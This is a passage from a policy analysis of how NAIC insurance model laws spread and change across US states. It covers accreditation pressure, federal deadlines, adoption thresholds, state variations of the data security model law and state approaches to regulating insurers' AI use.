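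Partial adoption also limits what research on diffusion can establish. A study of adoption dates counts a state as an adopter even if the state removed the model's penalties and passed the rest. Simple models may do well in such studies partly because states can pass them whole, whereas just as many states may adopt a long model but pass only parts of it.

Counting jurisdictions equally can also mislead, because Guam counts as much as California even though a model law adopted in California protects far more people. The NAIC already uses a better measure, share of premiums, for votes on its Valuation Manual, which sets the reserves life insurers must hold. The NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2026) reports that 51 jurisdictions, representing 97.67% of the relevant premiums, voted to amend the manual in August 2026. A similar percentage for each model law would show how much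 of the market it reaches.

The NAIC's list changes between editions. The July 2026 edition omitted the 2020 holding-company amendments and the lender-placed insurance act without explanation. Anyone tracking a model therefore needs to keep the earlier editions, or they will lose track of a model whose adoption stopped at three states.

### Uniform laws and copied bills

States also share texts through the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that has drafted laws for all the states since 1892. It has no accreditation programme and, like the NAIC, cannot enact anything. In 1999 it produced two acts on digital commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is short and mainly allows electronic records and signatures to be as valid as paper ones, became law in 49 states. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a long code on software licences, became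 law only in Virginia and Maryland. Consumer groups and libraries opposed it, and several states passed laws to protect their residents from its terms.

The contrast fits the finding that simple laws spread more easily, but the shorter act also had much less opposition. In 2000 Congress passed an electronic signatures law that let a state apply the shorter act in place of parts of the federal law. States therefore adopted the shorter act partly because of federal law, as well as because it was well drafted.

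Two states that appear to follow each other may both have copied the same interest group's draft, which researchers can detect by comparing the wording of bills but not from their dates alone. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* describes research in which political scientists collected every enacted bill on abortion insurance coverage and the justifiable use of force, two subjects on which interest groups had promoted model bills. The researchers expected legislators to borrow from these groups because legislators and their staff are short of time and need legal language.

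Technology provisions pass from states to national bodies as well as from national bodies to states. Boyce noted that the NAIC's data security law closely follows a cybersecurity rule that New York's financial regulator wrote, including its requirement to report a breach within 72 hours. Other states then enacted the NAIC's model. A bill's language can reach other states even if the bill fails, as it did when NCOIL borrowed from two failed Florida bills. A count of enacted laws would miss that route.

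### Advice for a drafter

Drafters who want to simplify a model law should start with the parts that states can supply themselves. They can use each state's existing definitions, penalties and hearing procedures instead of writing new ones, and can keep to one subject. To be binding, the law must still include a duty, the power to check compliance and a consequence for a breach.

The research suggests that states would more readily require insurers to keep an inventory of their AI models than to run a statistical test for discrimination like the one Colorado drafted. A drafter who wants both requirements could put them in separate acts so that opposition to the test does not delay the inventory.

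A model law can leave technical detail to a document that regulators update together. The Valuation Manual works this way, and in August 2026 the NAIC made 14 amendments to it in one vote. The mortgage guaranty amendments, by contrast, needed a separate bill in every state and got none. Courts may limit this kind of delegation to regulators, though, as Colorado's did over a life insurance standard.

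The evidence on neighbours suggests spreading the early effort across regions and political camps. Several quick adoptions by states of one party may persuade only similar states. Within each group, the best place to start is a state that has no law on the subject and whose commissioner is willing to testify for the bill. The legislative calendar also matters, because missing a session in Texas can delay a bill by two years.

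A slow first year does not reliably predict failure, as the data security law showed. Two or three full sessions without an adopter are much more worrying. So is a spring in which states adopt other models but not this one, since most legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year. Between March and July 2026, four jurisdictions became the first to adopt the amendments on public adjusters, who negotiate claims for policyholders, and two more adopted the receivership amendments to the holding-company act. No more jurisdictions adopted the data security law, the pet insurance act or the AI model bulletin.

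When states stop adopting a model law, its sponsors should ask the legislatures that haven't adopted it what they objected to. If the obstacle is a particular clause, an amendment may help. If legislators say their state doesn't have the problem the law addresses, rewriting the text will probably not change their minds, and the NAIC could publish guidance instead. In August 2026 it published guidance for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug coverage for health plans. The NAIC noted that this document was not a model law and did not aim to set a uniform standard, so states can use as much of it as they like.

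## Deadlines, accreditation and federal threats as pressure on states

A state legislature can ignore a model law for years if waiting has no consequences. Two kinds of pressure have given states reason to act sooner. The NAIC can make a model law a condition of accreditation, so that a state without the law exposes its own insurers to extra costs. Congress or a federal agency can also announce that federal law will take over unless the states act by a certain date.

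### How accreditation works

The NAIC accredits 53 insurance departments: those of the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The state completes a self-evaluation, citing the law, regulation or practice that meets each standard.
2. NAIC lawyers check whether the state's laws comply.
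3. A review team, usually of three to eight people, spends three to five days at the department. It reads examination files, interviews staff and recommends a decision.
4. A committee of regulators decides in a closed meeting. It can put an accredited state on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation.
5. The state updates its self-evaluation every year and undergoes a full review every five years.

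The 22 standards on state law deal with solvency, an insurer's ability to pay its claims, including subjects such as capital, investments and annual audits. They apply only to the regulation of insurers that operate in more than one state. Most refer to an NAIC model, but a state rarely has to copy it word for word. For some models, including the one on examinations, the state's version must be "substantially similar". For others, such as the act on managing general agents (to whom insurers delegate underwriting), the state needs only a "regulatory framework".

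Adding a law to the list normally takes at least four years. The sponsor must explain how the law relates to solvency and report how many states already have it. After a one-year comment period, the committee and then the full NAIC membership must each approve the standard by a 60% vote. States then have at least two more years to comply. The committee can propose a faster schedule by a three-fourths vote.

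The penalty for lacking accreditation falls on a state's insurers. A company that sells in 30 states could in principle face 30 financial examinations. Under the model law on examinations, other states may accept the home state's report instead, but generally only if the home state's department was accredited at the time. Insurers based in an unaccredited state might therefore have to pay for extra examinations. Randall (1999), in *Insurance Regulation in the United States*, explains that these insurers were expected to lobby their legislature to comply or move to an accredited state, taking tax revenue and jobs with them.

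### Origins and early criticism

Between 1986 and 1992, 276 US insurers became insolvent, according to *Insurance Regulation* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. A House subcommittee investigated several large failures and blamed state regulators as well as the companies. Most states did not require insurers to have their annual statements independently verified, and examiners typically visited only every three to five years. In 1992 and 1993, Representative John Dingell introduced bills to create a federal solvency regulator.

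The NAIC adopted its standards in June 1989, while Congress was investigating, and began accrediting states a year later. Ohio's commissioner, Harold Duryee, told colleagues in 1991 that strong departments were the only way of "staving off the federal regulation".

GAO doubted that the programme would produce strong departments. Fogel (1993), in *Insurance Regulation*, told Congress that the NAIC had mostly failed to specify what "substantially similar" meant, so review teams accepted many departures from the models. The NAIC had also accredited Texas, North Dakota and Minnesota without telling the public that their accreditation depended on passing another full review within a year.

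Fogel's most detailed example concerned dividends. The NAIC tightened its holding-company act in 1986 after a parent company drained its insurance subsidiaries to pay its own debts. Under the old rule, a life insurer needed approval for a dividend above the greater of 10% of its surplus (assets minus liabilities) or its yearly operating gain. The new rule used the lesser of the two. An insurer with a $200 million surplus and a $50 million gain could pay up to $50 million without approval under the old rule, but only $20 million under the new one.

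In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to use the stricter wording exactly. Insurers, regulators and legislators protested, and the NAIC then accepted eight alternatives. As of April 1993, 29 states, including 11 that the NAIC had accredited, did not meet the strict rule. Six states that already had the strict rule had adopted the newly accepted looser language or were considering it. Accepting looser wording as equivalent can therefore weaken existing law as well as allow states to differ.

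Reviewers also had trouble judging how well a department used its powers. In Tennessee, thieves looted a life insurer in 1991, and the department missed the theft in two examinations, one of which focused on the company's investments. The examination that found the theft earned the department good marks in its accreditation review of February 2000. The NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation the next month, but only because the state averaged 2.98 on financial analysis, below the required 3.0. Tennessee regained accreditation that September.

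GAO nonetheless concluded in 2001 that the programme had made solvency regulation far more consistent. States employed 471 financial analysts in 2000, up from 165 in 1990. The NAIC's standards now also cover how departments review new insurers and changes of ownership, which fills a gap that GAO identified after the Tennessee fraud.

### New York without accreditation

New York was one of the first two states to earn accreditation, in December 1990. The NAIC suspended the state's accreditation in March 1993 because the legislature had not enacted two newly required model laws, one on managing general agents and one on intermediaries who arrange reinsurance. Guy Velella, who chaired the state senate's insurance committee, had held up both. He argued that the NAIC was usurping the state's sovereignty and introduced a bill to retaliate against any state that penalized New York's insurers.

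The NAIC told Congress that New York had "an excellent department" and that the suspension proved the programme's rigour. Randall concluded instead that if an excellent department could fail, the standards might be measuring the wrong things. The NAIC's position is defensible, since a good department may still need particular legal powers, but it made the suspension look like a dispute about paperwork.

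The penalty was also easy to avoid. States often examine large insurers jointly, and other states could accept a report if one examiner from an accredited state had taken part and swore that the work met that state's standards. Some unaccredited states delayed the penalty's effects by scheduling examinations just before it began in January 1994. The NAIC had refused to accredit Vermont because of how the state treated insurers owned by their policyholders, but accredited it in 1995 after suspending the disputed requirement.

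New York regained accreditation in September 2009, more than 16 years after losing it. Its former superintendent, Eric Dinallo, said a key reason for the delay was that the state had no law on risk-based capital until 2008 (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). Such laws tie the capital an insurer must hold to the risks it takes. A state with such a large insurance market could evidently manage without accreditation, but smaller states had less reason to assume that other states would keep trusting their examinations of insurers.

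### The holding-company amendments

The 2020 amendments to the holding-company act, which 49 jurisdictions had enacted by March 2026, are the best recent evidence that accreditation pressure can work. The act was already an accreditation standard, and in 2021 regulators proposed adding the amendments to that standard. On the ordinary timetable, the change would have taken effect in January 2026, which gave legislatures a deadline and several sessions to meet it.

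Two facts complicate this explanation. A 2017 agreement with the European Union called on US regulators to assess capital across whole insurance groups, which gave states another reason to adopt the amendments. Far fewer jurisdictions had made the matching changes to the companion regulation, although the accreditation standard calls for them too. Some of those that hadn't may have relied on the NAIC's rule that a state can meet a standard through administrative practice.

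### Federal deadlines

Congress and federal agencies have also used deadlines to push states towards common insurance rules.

| Source of pressure | Deadline | If states missed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 Supreme Court decision and 1945 Act | June 30, 1948 | Federal antitrust law would apply fully where states did not regulate | Every state passed rating laws |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | November 2002 | A national body would license agents working across state lines | Enough states accepted one another's licences |
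| US–EU reinsurance agreement, 2017 | September 2022 | Federal officials could preempt conflicting state laws | 46 jurisdictions had amended their statutes by January 2022 |
| Treasury report, 2017 | October 2022 | Congress should pass a data security law, the Treasury said | 21 states had the model law by about mid-2022; Congress passed no such law |

Before 1944, many fire insurers set prices together through rating bureaus. Federal prosecutors charged one such association and its 198 member companies with fixing prices, and the Supreme Court ruled that insurance was interstate commerce, which brought it under antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act gave the states until January 1, 1948 to regulate the business themselves, and Congress later extended the deadline by six months (Hartman and Lange, *Rate Regulation and the Casualty Actuary*, 1968). According to Brook's *Public Interest and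 the Commissioners'-All Industry Laws*, every state passed rating legislation between 1945 and 1948, mostly in 1947.

The deadline succeeded partly because powerful insurers wanted the laws. The NAIC drafted the models with the All-Industry Committee, which had 19 member associations. Brook, a lawyer who opposed the laws, counted five that represented fire and casualty companies which had fixed rates together for years. The new laws let these companies keep fixing rates together under state supervision and made their independent competitors file rates. Brook argued that state regulation, once meant to protect the public from price-fixing, now protected the price-fixers from competition.

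In the NAIC's more favourable account, regulators won stronger control over prices than the industry would otherwise have accepted. The two accounts are compatible, because companies facing antitrust prosecution had good reason to accept supervision in exchange for permission to keep setting rates together.

Near-universal adoption did not make the law uniform. California let bureaus operate without requiring insurers to file their rates. Hartman and Lange found that one state might approve almost every filing while another, with a similar version of the model, accepted only those that followed its preferred formula. In 1967 only nine states defined an "excessive" rate, and only ten defined an "unfairly discriminatory" one. Congress had made antitrust immunity depend on whether a state regulated insurance, so states did not need to regulate it in the same way.

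By the 1990s, an insurance agent selling in many states needed a separate licence in each, often under different rules. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 provided for a National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers to take over multistate licensing unless, within three years, a majority of states made their licensing laws uniform or accepted one another's licences.

The NAIC worked on both, as GAO's *State Insurance Regulation* (2002) describes, but accepting other states' licences was easier because each state could keep its own rules for resident agents. In September 2002 the NAIC certified that 35 states had met the condition, and the national body was not created. Several states, including California and Florida, stayed out of the arrangement for years. In 2015 Congress created the national body without waiting for the states, but years later the body still had no working board.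 The 1999 deadline led enough states to accept each other's licences to satisfy the Act, but it did not produce a single set of licensing rules.

States traditionally made foreign reinsurers deposit collateral in the United States to guarantee payment. European companies objected to the expense, and federal officials began negotiating with the EU. In September 2016 the NAIC asked Congress to press the negotiators to protect state rules, according to Rough Notes' *NAIC calls out the European Union's end run*. A year later, the United States and the EU signed an agreement that gave states five years to remove the collateral requirement for qualifying European reinsurers. After that, federal officials could preempt any state law that still conflicted with the agreement.

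After that, state officials largely stopped resisting. The NAIC revised its reinsurance models in June 2019, and the legislators' council, NCOIL, backed them the following month in its *In Continued Support of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2019). A state that refused to change its law could expect to lose the collateral rule anyway. States also had little room to vary the provisions on European reinsurers, because the new law had to match the agreement's terms.

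The revised models also gave states another reason to stay accredited. They exempt reinsurers based in certain "Reciprocal Jurisdictions" from posting collateral, and *Credit for Reinsurance Model Brief June 2021* (2021) lists US states that meet the accreditation requirements among these. A reinsurer could therefore lose the exemption if its home state lost accreditation. The reinsurance models are also accreditation standards, so adopting them helped a state both avoid federal preemption and keep its accreditation.

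In October 2017 the Treasury urged states to adopt the NAIC's new data security model law promptly, and recommended that Congress legislate if the states did not have uniform rules within five years. Adoption picked up in 2021, the year before the deadline. The warning may have prompted some legislatures to act, although large cyberattacks could also explain part of the increase.

The Treasury had no power to carry out the threat itself. The deadline passed, Congress did not impose a national rule, and adoption slowed again.

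### A threshold instead of a deadline

States can also reduce the risk of acting first by agreeing that a law will take effect only when enough of them have passed it. The NAIC used this approach to change how life insurers calculate reserves, the money they set aside for future claims. The older calculation relied on fixed formulas, while principle-based reserving lets insurers use more of their own data and models, within limits set by the NAIC's Valuation Manual.

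In 2009 the NAIC amended its Standard Valuation Law to introduce the new method. The manual would come into force only after at least 42 jurisdictions, accounting for more than 75% of the relevant premiums, had enacted the amendments. States reached that threshold in 2016, and the manual took effect in January 2017.

Without the threshold, the first few states to change would have made their insurers run both the old and new calculations. Suppose a state loses 3 points by changing with only a few others and gains 5 by changing with most of them.

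| State's choice | Few others enact | Most others enact |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Enact with immediate effect | −3 | +5 |
| Enact with a threshold | 0 | +5 |

If *p* is the chance that most other states will enact the law, enacting it immediately is worthwhile only when 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above 37.5%. Every legislature could favour the reform and still wait because it doubted that enough others would enact it. With the threshold, enacting the law is never worse than waiting, whatever the others do.

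The threshold needed to count both jurisdictions and premiums, because forty-two small jurisdictions might represent too little of the market to justify the change, while a few large states could supply most of the premiums without broad agreement. Its drawback was that the first states to enact the law got no benefit from it for several years. A threshold also would not have persuaded a state that opposed the new method. Accreditation added some pressure, because the Standard Valuation Law is on the list of required models.

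### Why some pressure worked better

Threats worked best when the law already set out the consequence. After June 1948, antitrust law would have applied to unregulated insurance without another vote in Congress. The 1999 Act provided for the national licensing body, and federal officials already had the power to preempt state reinsurance laws. The Treasury's threat depended on action by a future Congress, which made it easier to ignore.

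Even a vague threat of federal action can lead the NAIC to write a model law. In 2004 it adopted one on market conduct as one of several efforts to show Congress that federal direction was unnecessary, according to Insurance Journal's *NAIC Adopts Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2004). Congress was then considering a draft bill, the SMART Act, which never became law. The draft gave the commissioners a reason to agree on a text but set no deadline for state legislatures to enact it.

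Pressure on states also weakens when the threat of federal legislation recedes. The main sponsors of the insurance bills lost influence when Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. Randall shows that the NAIC then extended several accreditation deadlines and loosened the standards. Insurers had also put pressure on the NAIC by withholding fees, partly because they objected to its work on market conduct. Accreditation still outlasted the federal threat that had produced it, because every state continued to face periodic reviews.

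How uniform state laws became depended on what states had to do to avoid the consequence. They could satisfy the 1945 Act with very different rating laws and the 1999 Act by accepting one another's licences. The reinsurance agreement and the Valuation Manual led to more uniform rules because each supplied detailed terms. Deadlines were not the only reason states adopted these laws. Federal officials tend to set a deadline when an issue already has support, and in the 1940s most states also wanted to protect their power to tax insurers.

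### What AI law has and lacks

An AI model law for insurers could in theory become an accreditation standard, but the programme's focus on solvency is an obstacle. In 1991 an NAIC subcommittee published a draft that would have required 14 market-conduct models for accreditation, and the NAIC adopted none of those requirements. A law against proxy discrimination would face the same obstacle. A law on AI that insurers use to set reserves or choose investments would be easier to include, because errors there can threaten an insurer's ability to pay claims.

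AI examination questions could spread faster. Accredited departments must generally follow the NAIC's handbook for financial examiners, and changes to it do not have to go through the four-year process. If the NAIC put questions from AIRES into it, every accredited department would have a reason to ask them without waiting for its legislature. Insurers would have to answer, but the questions alone would not forbid any use of AI.

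Outside insurance, state AI regulators have no accreditation programme and no established system of relying on one another's examinations. They could build a similar system by agreeing to accept an audit of an AI developer from any state that met common standards. Developers would have a reason to support those standards, since one audit could replace several. But states would first need laws requiring the audits and agencies able to judge them.

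Current federal moves against state AI laws discourage states from legislating, whereas the 1999 Act gave states time to agree and set out how they could avoid federal intervention. Congress could set similar terms for AI, for example by giving states three years to adopt a common rule on reporting serious incidents before a federal rule took effect.

States could use a threshold without Congress. A threshold would suit a shared reporting form or a joint registry of AI developers, because both become more useful as more states join. It would be a poor choice for a law requiring companies to tell people when AI has affected a decision about them, because that law can help one state's residents even if no other state passes it.

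## Keeping the text the same from state to state

Pressure can get a model law through many legislatures, but each one can change the text before passing it. Legislators may add exemptions or move a deadline. A state may skip amendments the NAIC adopts later, and two states may interpret identical wording differently. Nearly all of this has happened to the NAIC's Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668), and the association has spent several years trying to limit the effects.

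### A model law built on one state's rule

In 2015 Congress was considering a data security bill that worried both the commissioners and the insurance industry, and the NAIC decided to write a model law for insurance instead. According to the NAIC's *Project History* (2017), the first draft combined parts of the bill with a text from several insurance trade associations.

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies took effect on March 1, 2017. At the NAIC's next national meeting, the state's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged the commissioners to adopt it as the model law. They instead used many of its provisions in their fourth draft, including its definition of the information that companies must protect. According to a drafting note in the final text, a company that complies with New York's regulation is meant to count as complying with the model too.

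The NAIC adopted the model in October 2017 and attached it to the NAIC's *Statement for the Record* (2018), written for a congressional hearing. It applies to insurers, agents and other businesses with a licence from the insurance department. A licensed business must:

- assess the risks to its customers' private information and keep a written security programme to manage them;
- choose its vendors with care and require them to protect the information they handle;
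- promptly investigate a suspected breach;
- notify the commissioner within 72 hours of determining that a breach has occurred, if certain conditions are met.

The business must always notify its home state of a breach. It must also notify any other state where the breach affects at least 250 residents, if the breach is likely to cause material harm or must already be reported to a government body under another law. Insurers must also certify to their home state each year that their security programme complies.

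The model leaves blanks in two important places, where each state inserts its general penalty statute and its existing law on telling customers about a breach. About 48 states already had breach notification laws, often with different terms. Two states could therefore enact #668 word for word and still have different fines and different notices to customers.

### How five states changed it

The *State Data Security Framework Survey* (2020) from CIAB, a trade association for insurance agents and brokers, compared ten states' laws with the model. The table shows five of those laws as they stood in August 2020. The third column gives the deadline for an insurer that confirms a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday, assuming no public holidays.

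| Text | Time to notify the commissioner | Friday example | Businesses too small to need a security programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model | 72 hours | Monday, 5 p.m. | Fewer than 10 employees |
| South Carolina | 72 hours | Monday, 5 p.m. | Fewer than 10 employees |
| Ohio | 3 business days | Wednesday | Fewer than 20 employees, under $5 million in revenue or under $10 million in assets |
| Indiana | 3 business days | Wednesday | Fewer than 50 employees, under $5 million in revenue or under $10 million in assets |
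| Virginia | 3 business days | Wednesday | None |
| Michigan | 10 business days | Friday, two weeks later | Fewer than 25 employees |

An agency with 30 employees, $6 million in revenue and $12 million in assets would need a written security programme in all of these states except Indiana.

When a deadline starts to run can matter more than how many days it allows. CIAB read Connecticut's law as allowing three business days from the breach itself, whereas the model law counts from the company's determination that a breach occurred. On that reading, an insurer that discovered a month-old intrusion would already have missed Connecticut's deadline.

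States also changed which breaches a company has to report. Under the model, an insurer must tell its home state about any breach. The Ohio Revised Code's *Notification to superintendent* (2019) requires a home-state insurer to report a breach only if it is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a consumer or to the insurer's operations. An insurer based in South Carolina would have to report a harmless breach that an Ohio insurer would not.

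Because the model leaves the penalty clause blank, the fine for a late notice depends on each state's insurance code. Ohio and Indiana also added an affirmative defence. If a company is sued over a breach blamed on poor security, it can defeat the claim by proving that it complied with the law. The model neither creates a private right to sue nor limits existing ones.

Virginia's law is hard to rank as weaker or stricter than the model. Its deadline is usually a little later, but the survey found no exemption for small businesses. It also protects passport and military identification numbers, which the model does not list, and requires specific security measures where the model lets a company choose from a list.

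Michigan's law contains a clause that the NAIC had rejected. During the drafting, some industry groups asked for wording that would make #668 the "exclusive state standard", so that companies would not also have to follow other state laws on data security. The NAIC's drafters said this was no longer necessary because the model no longer included its own rules for notifying customers. The clause reappeared in TALHI's *Data Security Model Law with Suggested Revisions* (2018), a redraft by a Texas insurers' association. The Michigan Legislature enacted almost the same words later that year in *Data Security* (2018). Legislators may have taken the wording from elsewhere, since earlier NAIC drafts had included similar language.

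Most of the text stayed the same from state to state. Alston & Bird found Michigan's law identical to South Carolina's in most key respects, including the security programme, the board's role and the annual certification, but the notice deadlines differed.

### One form for 28 versions

By April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the clause that lists what a breach notice must contain. The model law's list has 13 items, from the date of the breach to the results of any internal review.

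An insurer can manage differences between states' security requirements by writing one programme that satisfies the strictest state, but it has to send each state a separate notice of a cyberattack while it is still dealing with the attack. Michael Peterson of Virginia, who chairs the NAIC's cybersecurity group, said the sections on security and investigation add little cost for each extra state, according to the NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2026). The difficulties come from the sections on notices and on commissioners' powers. Colton Schulz of North Dakota added that most states still receive notices by email, which is much less secure than a dedicated system.

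In late 2024 the NAIC began planning a single online portal. It would work as follows:

1. The company fills in one standard form that covers every participating state's requirements.
2. It selects the states it has to notify.
3. Only those states' insurance departments can read the notice, and only if their state has enacted a version of the notice clause.
4. The company updates the form as its investigation continues.

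The NAIC estimated that an experienced team of its own staff could build the portal in about eight months, while outside consultants would cost $2.1 million. Peterson argued that the portal might lead more states to enact #668, because each new law would add less work for companies. States that kept the model's wording should not need to amend their laws to use the portal, since that wording lets the commissioner direct how companies submit notices electronically.

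The portal would standardize the form but leave the deadlines and reporting conditions as they are. A company would still have to work out which states to notify and by when. It could avoid much of that work by notifying every state within 72 hours, but some states would then receive reports their laws do not require.

Insurers mostly supported the idea but worried about putting so much sensitive information in one place. Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies pointed to the questions about failed security controls and how a company is repairing them, because detailed answers could help an attacker. Peterson replied that companies usually give brief answers and that regulators can ask for more detail separately.

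On June 2, 2026, NAIC staff showed regulators a prototype. About nine days later, an intruder gained access to part of the NAIC's systems, according to InsureReinsure's *The NAIC's PeopleSoft Breach* (2026). *The NAIC Data Breach* (2026), by the law firm Mitchell Williams, attributes the attack to a group called ShinyHunters, which was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software.

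The breach undercut the NAIC's case for hosting the portal, even though the portal did not yet exist and a flaw in PeopleSoft is weak evidence of how safe other software would be. The NAIC's proposal had described accepting sensitive data as "something NAIC does well" and had relied on a yearly public report by outside auditors to reassure companies.

By then the cybersecurity group and the NAIC's technology committee had approved the project. In August the committee's chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, asked that Texas commissioner Amanda Crawford lead a security review before the Executive Committee considered the project. Yaworsky hoped the review would be brief but gave no date for finishing it.

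### Rebates, and what counts as adoption

State laws on insurance rebates show how uncertain the meaning of "adopted" can be. A rebate is something of value, beyond what the policy promises, that an insurer or agent gives a customer to win the sale. States began banning rebates in the late 19th century, partly because agents could use them to favour some customers over others. The bans later hindered insurers that wanted to give customers devices or services to prevent losses.

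In 2021 the NAIC amended its Unfair Trade Practices Act to allow such services, along with small gifts and raffles, but let each state set its own limit on gifts. A drafting note suggests 5% of the premium or $250, whichever is less, so the limit on a $1,200 policy would be $60. NCOIL was preparing its own version with a fixed limit of $250 per person per year.

*Modernizing Anti-Rebate Laws* (Parson, Marlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia with five parts of the amended model. It classes 11 jurisdictions as having adopted the model, 15 as aligned with it and 25 as neither. Only Wyoming fully matched all five parts. Twenty-four jurisdictions clearly allowed services that reduce risk, but only 10 clearly allowed raffles.

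These categories depend partly on judgement. Kansas and Kentucky received the same score on every part, yet Kansas is listed in the table as an adopter and Kentucky as merely aligned. Iowa reported that it had added the model's language on services, but it is in the table's "neither" group. The totals in the article also differ from those in its table. It is still reasonable to say that about half the states have something close to the 2021 text, but not to give an exact count.

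The researchers' interviews help explain why states took some parts and left others. Insurers wanted to offer services that prevent losses. Agents were divided because small agencies feared that large ones could afford better extras. In one state that had not adopted the model, agents reportedly preferred the existing ambiguity because it let them "work in the grey areas". Few people responded to some of the researchers' enquiries, so these accounts may not be typical, but they suggest that states can pass the parts of a model that have organized support and leave out the rest.

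### The same AI bulletin under different laws

Even the AI model bulletin, which didn't need a legislature's vote, took different legal forms in different states. According to the NAIC, Massachusetts and Maryland issued bulletins, Hawaii a commissioner's memorandum and Nebraska a guidance document.

The larger difference comes from the laws behind these documents. What counts as an Adverse Consumer Outcome under the bulletin depends on the standards each state already enforces, so outcomes could differ even if all four states kept the NAIC's definition. If a car insurer's AI system raised a customer's premium because of a poor credit score, the increase would be an Adverse Consumer Outcome in Massachusetts and Hawaii, which do not allow credit scores in car insurance pricing. The same increase could be lawful in Nebraska, which follows NCOIL's act on credit information. Maryland bans credit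 scores for home insurance, so the answer there could depend on the type of policy.

An insurer operating in all four states therefore cannot test its system once against the bulletin and assume the result holds in every state. It needs a list of standards for each state, even where the wording on AI is identical.

### Ways to keep a text uniform

The NAIC usually asks states to enact a model with as few changes as possible. South Carolina did so with #668, at least in the parts that CIAB compared. But a faithful copy can become outdated. #668 was largely based on a New York regulation, and the model's drafting note cites the March 2017 version. New York has since amended that regulation, as its financial regulator explained to the NAIC in June 2025. If the NAIC amends a model, each legislature has to act again, and some will not, as happened with the holding-company amendments.

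Connecticut and New Hampshire reduced the burden of differing state laws without making the laws identical. Their versions of #668 let companies meet the security programme requirement by complying with New York's regulation. In the model, that idea appears only in a drafting note, which does not become law unless a legislature puts it in the statute. This approach suits a state that trusts another state's rule, but it gives the other state considerable influence over what companies do.

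A statute can also incorporate an outside document by reference, as states do with the Valuation Manual. The NAIC can then update the rule in all those states at once, but a court might reject the delegation. Referring only to a particular edition avoids that problem, but then every state must update its reference whenever the document changes.

Shared guides for examiners can make practice more consistent across states without new laws. In August 2024, a forum of state financial regulators discussed the lack of clear expectations for testing compliance with Model Law #668, according to the NAIC. The cybersecurity group adopted a guide in September 2025. Under a draft of the guide, the NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law #668*, regulators would generally rely on the work of a company's home state, especially if that state has enacted a version of the law.

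Relying on the home state avoids duplicate examinations, but the home state enforces its own version of the law. If Indiana does not require a 30-person agency to have a security programme, South Carolina cannot rely on Indiana to check that the agency has one. Questions that start out uniform can also come to differ between states. In the AIRES trial, each participating state may change questions or add its own.

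### The insurance compact and the Colorado ruling

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact goes further than a shared text or guide because a single commission both writes the standard and reviews the product. An insurer can file a life insurance policy once and sell it in the member states. The commission applies its own reading of each clause, so nobody has to compare how dozens of departments read it.

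*Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* exposed a weakness in that arrangement. A customer died in the second year of a policy, when the compact's two-year standard still allowed a suicide exclusion but Colorado's one-year limit did not. A federal appeals court hearing the dispute over payment referred the question of delegation to the Colorado Supreme Court, and Colorado's limit prevailed.

The court's 2020 decision relied partly on the fact that Congress had not consented to the compact. Without that consent, the compact did not have the status of federal law, and Colorado's constitutional limits on delegation applied. Joining the compact did not authorize an outside commission to override another law the legislature had passed.

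The best argument against this result is that Colorado knew when it joined that the compact was meant to replace differing state rules for products insurers filed with the commission, and that any state could opt out of a standard it disliked. The argument for the result is that a beneficiary who relied on Colorado's statute would otherwise have lost its protection without any Colorado legislator voting to remove it.

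The ruling concerned only a conflict with an existing statute and left open whether the commission could set standards on subjects that Colorado law did not cover. States could prevent similar disputes by finding and amending conflicting statutes when they join a compact. Congress could also consent to the compact, which can give it the force of federal law.

An AI compact would probably conflict with more state statutes than the insurance compact does. The insurance compact covers a few types of product, while AI rules could affect hiring, housing, medicine and consumer protection, each of which has its own state statutes. A compact limited to a shared incident report or a common audit procedure would be easier to defend in court than one that let its commission decide which uses of AI are lawful.

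### Which differences are worth keeping

Variation between states made #668 possible. New York issued its own rule before the NAIC finished its model, and the commissioners then borrowed from that rule. If federal law had required every state to use the same text in 2016, New York could not have offered them an alternative.

A state may also want stronger protection than others will accept. A nine-person agency can hold private information as sensitive as an insurer's, and Virginia's version required an agency that size to have a security programme, although the model law did not. Indiana evidently gave more weight to the cost for small businesses. Legislators can reasonably disagree about that, and voters in each state can hold them responsible for what they decide.

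The difference between 72 hours and three business days is much harder to defend. It gives customers little or no extra protection, but a company has to track it during an emergency. Regulators also lose time when they receive notices in different formats. Yaworsky recalled that after large breaches in the health industry, regulators had struggled to coordinate their response without a common notification system.

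States could agree on forms, definitions and how deadlines run, and still be free to cover more companies or require stronger safeguards. The model law does roughly the reverse with penalties and customer notices, leaving differences between states in place whether or not they help anyone. For AI rules, states would give up little independence by adopting a common format for an insurer's inventory of its models, but a common definition of unfair discrimination would require some of them to abandon a policy they had chosen.

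Common forms would also help regulators learn more from state experiments. CIAB's survey can show that Indiana exempted more businesses than South Carolina, but not whether Indiana's customers suffered more breaches as a result. Regulators could start to find out if companies reported breaches the same way in both states.

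## Examining firms and enforcing the rule

Regulators find out whether insurers follow a rule mainly by examining them. In a financial examination, they check whether an insurer can pay its claims. In a market conduct examination, they look at how it treats customers when it sells policies, sets prices and handles claims. Examiners did both long before insurers used AI.

### How a bulletin gains force

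The AI model bulletin relies on older statutes for its force. State laws based on the NAIC's Model Law on Examinations require insurers to give examiners access to their books and records. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and an insurer that refuses a reasonable written request can lose its licence. An insurer must therefore answer an examiner's questions about how it uses AI, although it may ignore the bulletin's advice on managing AI.

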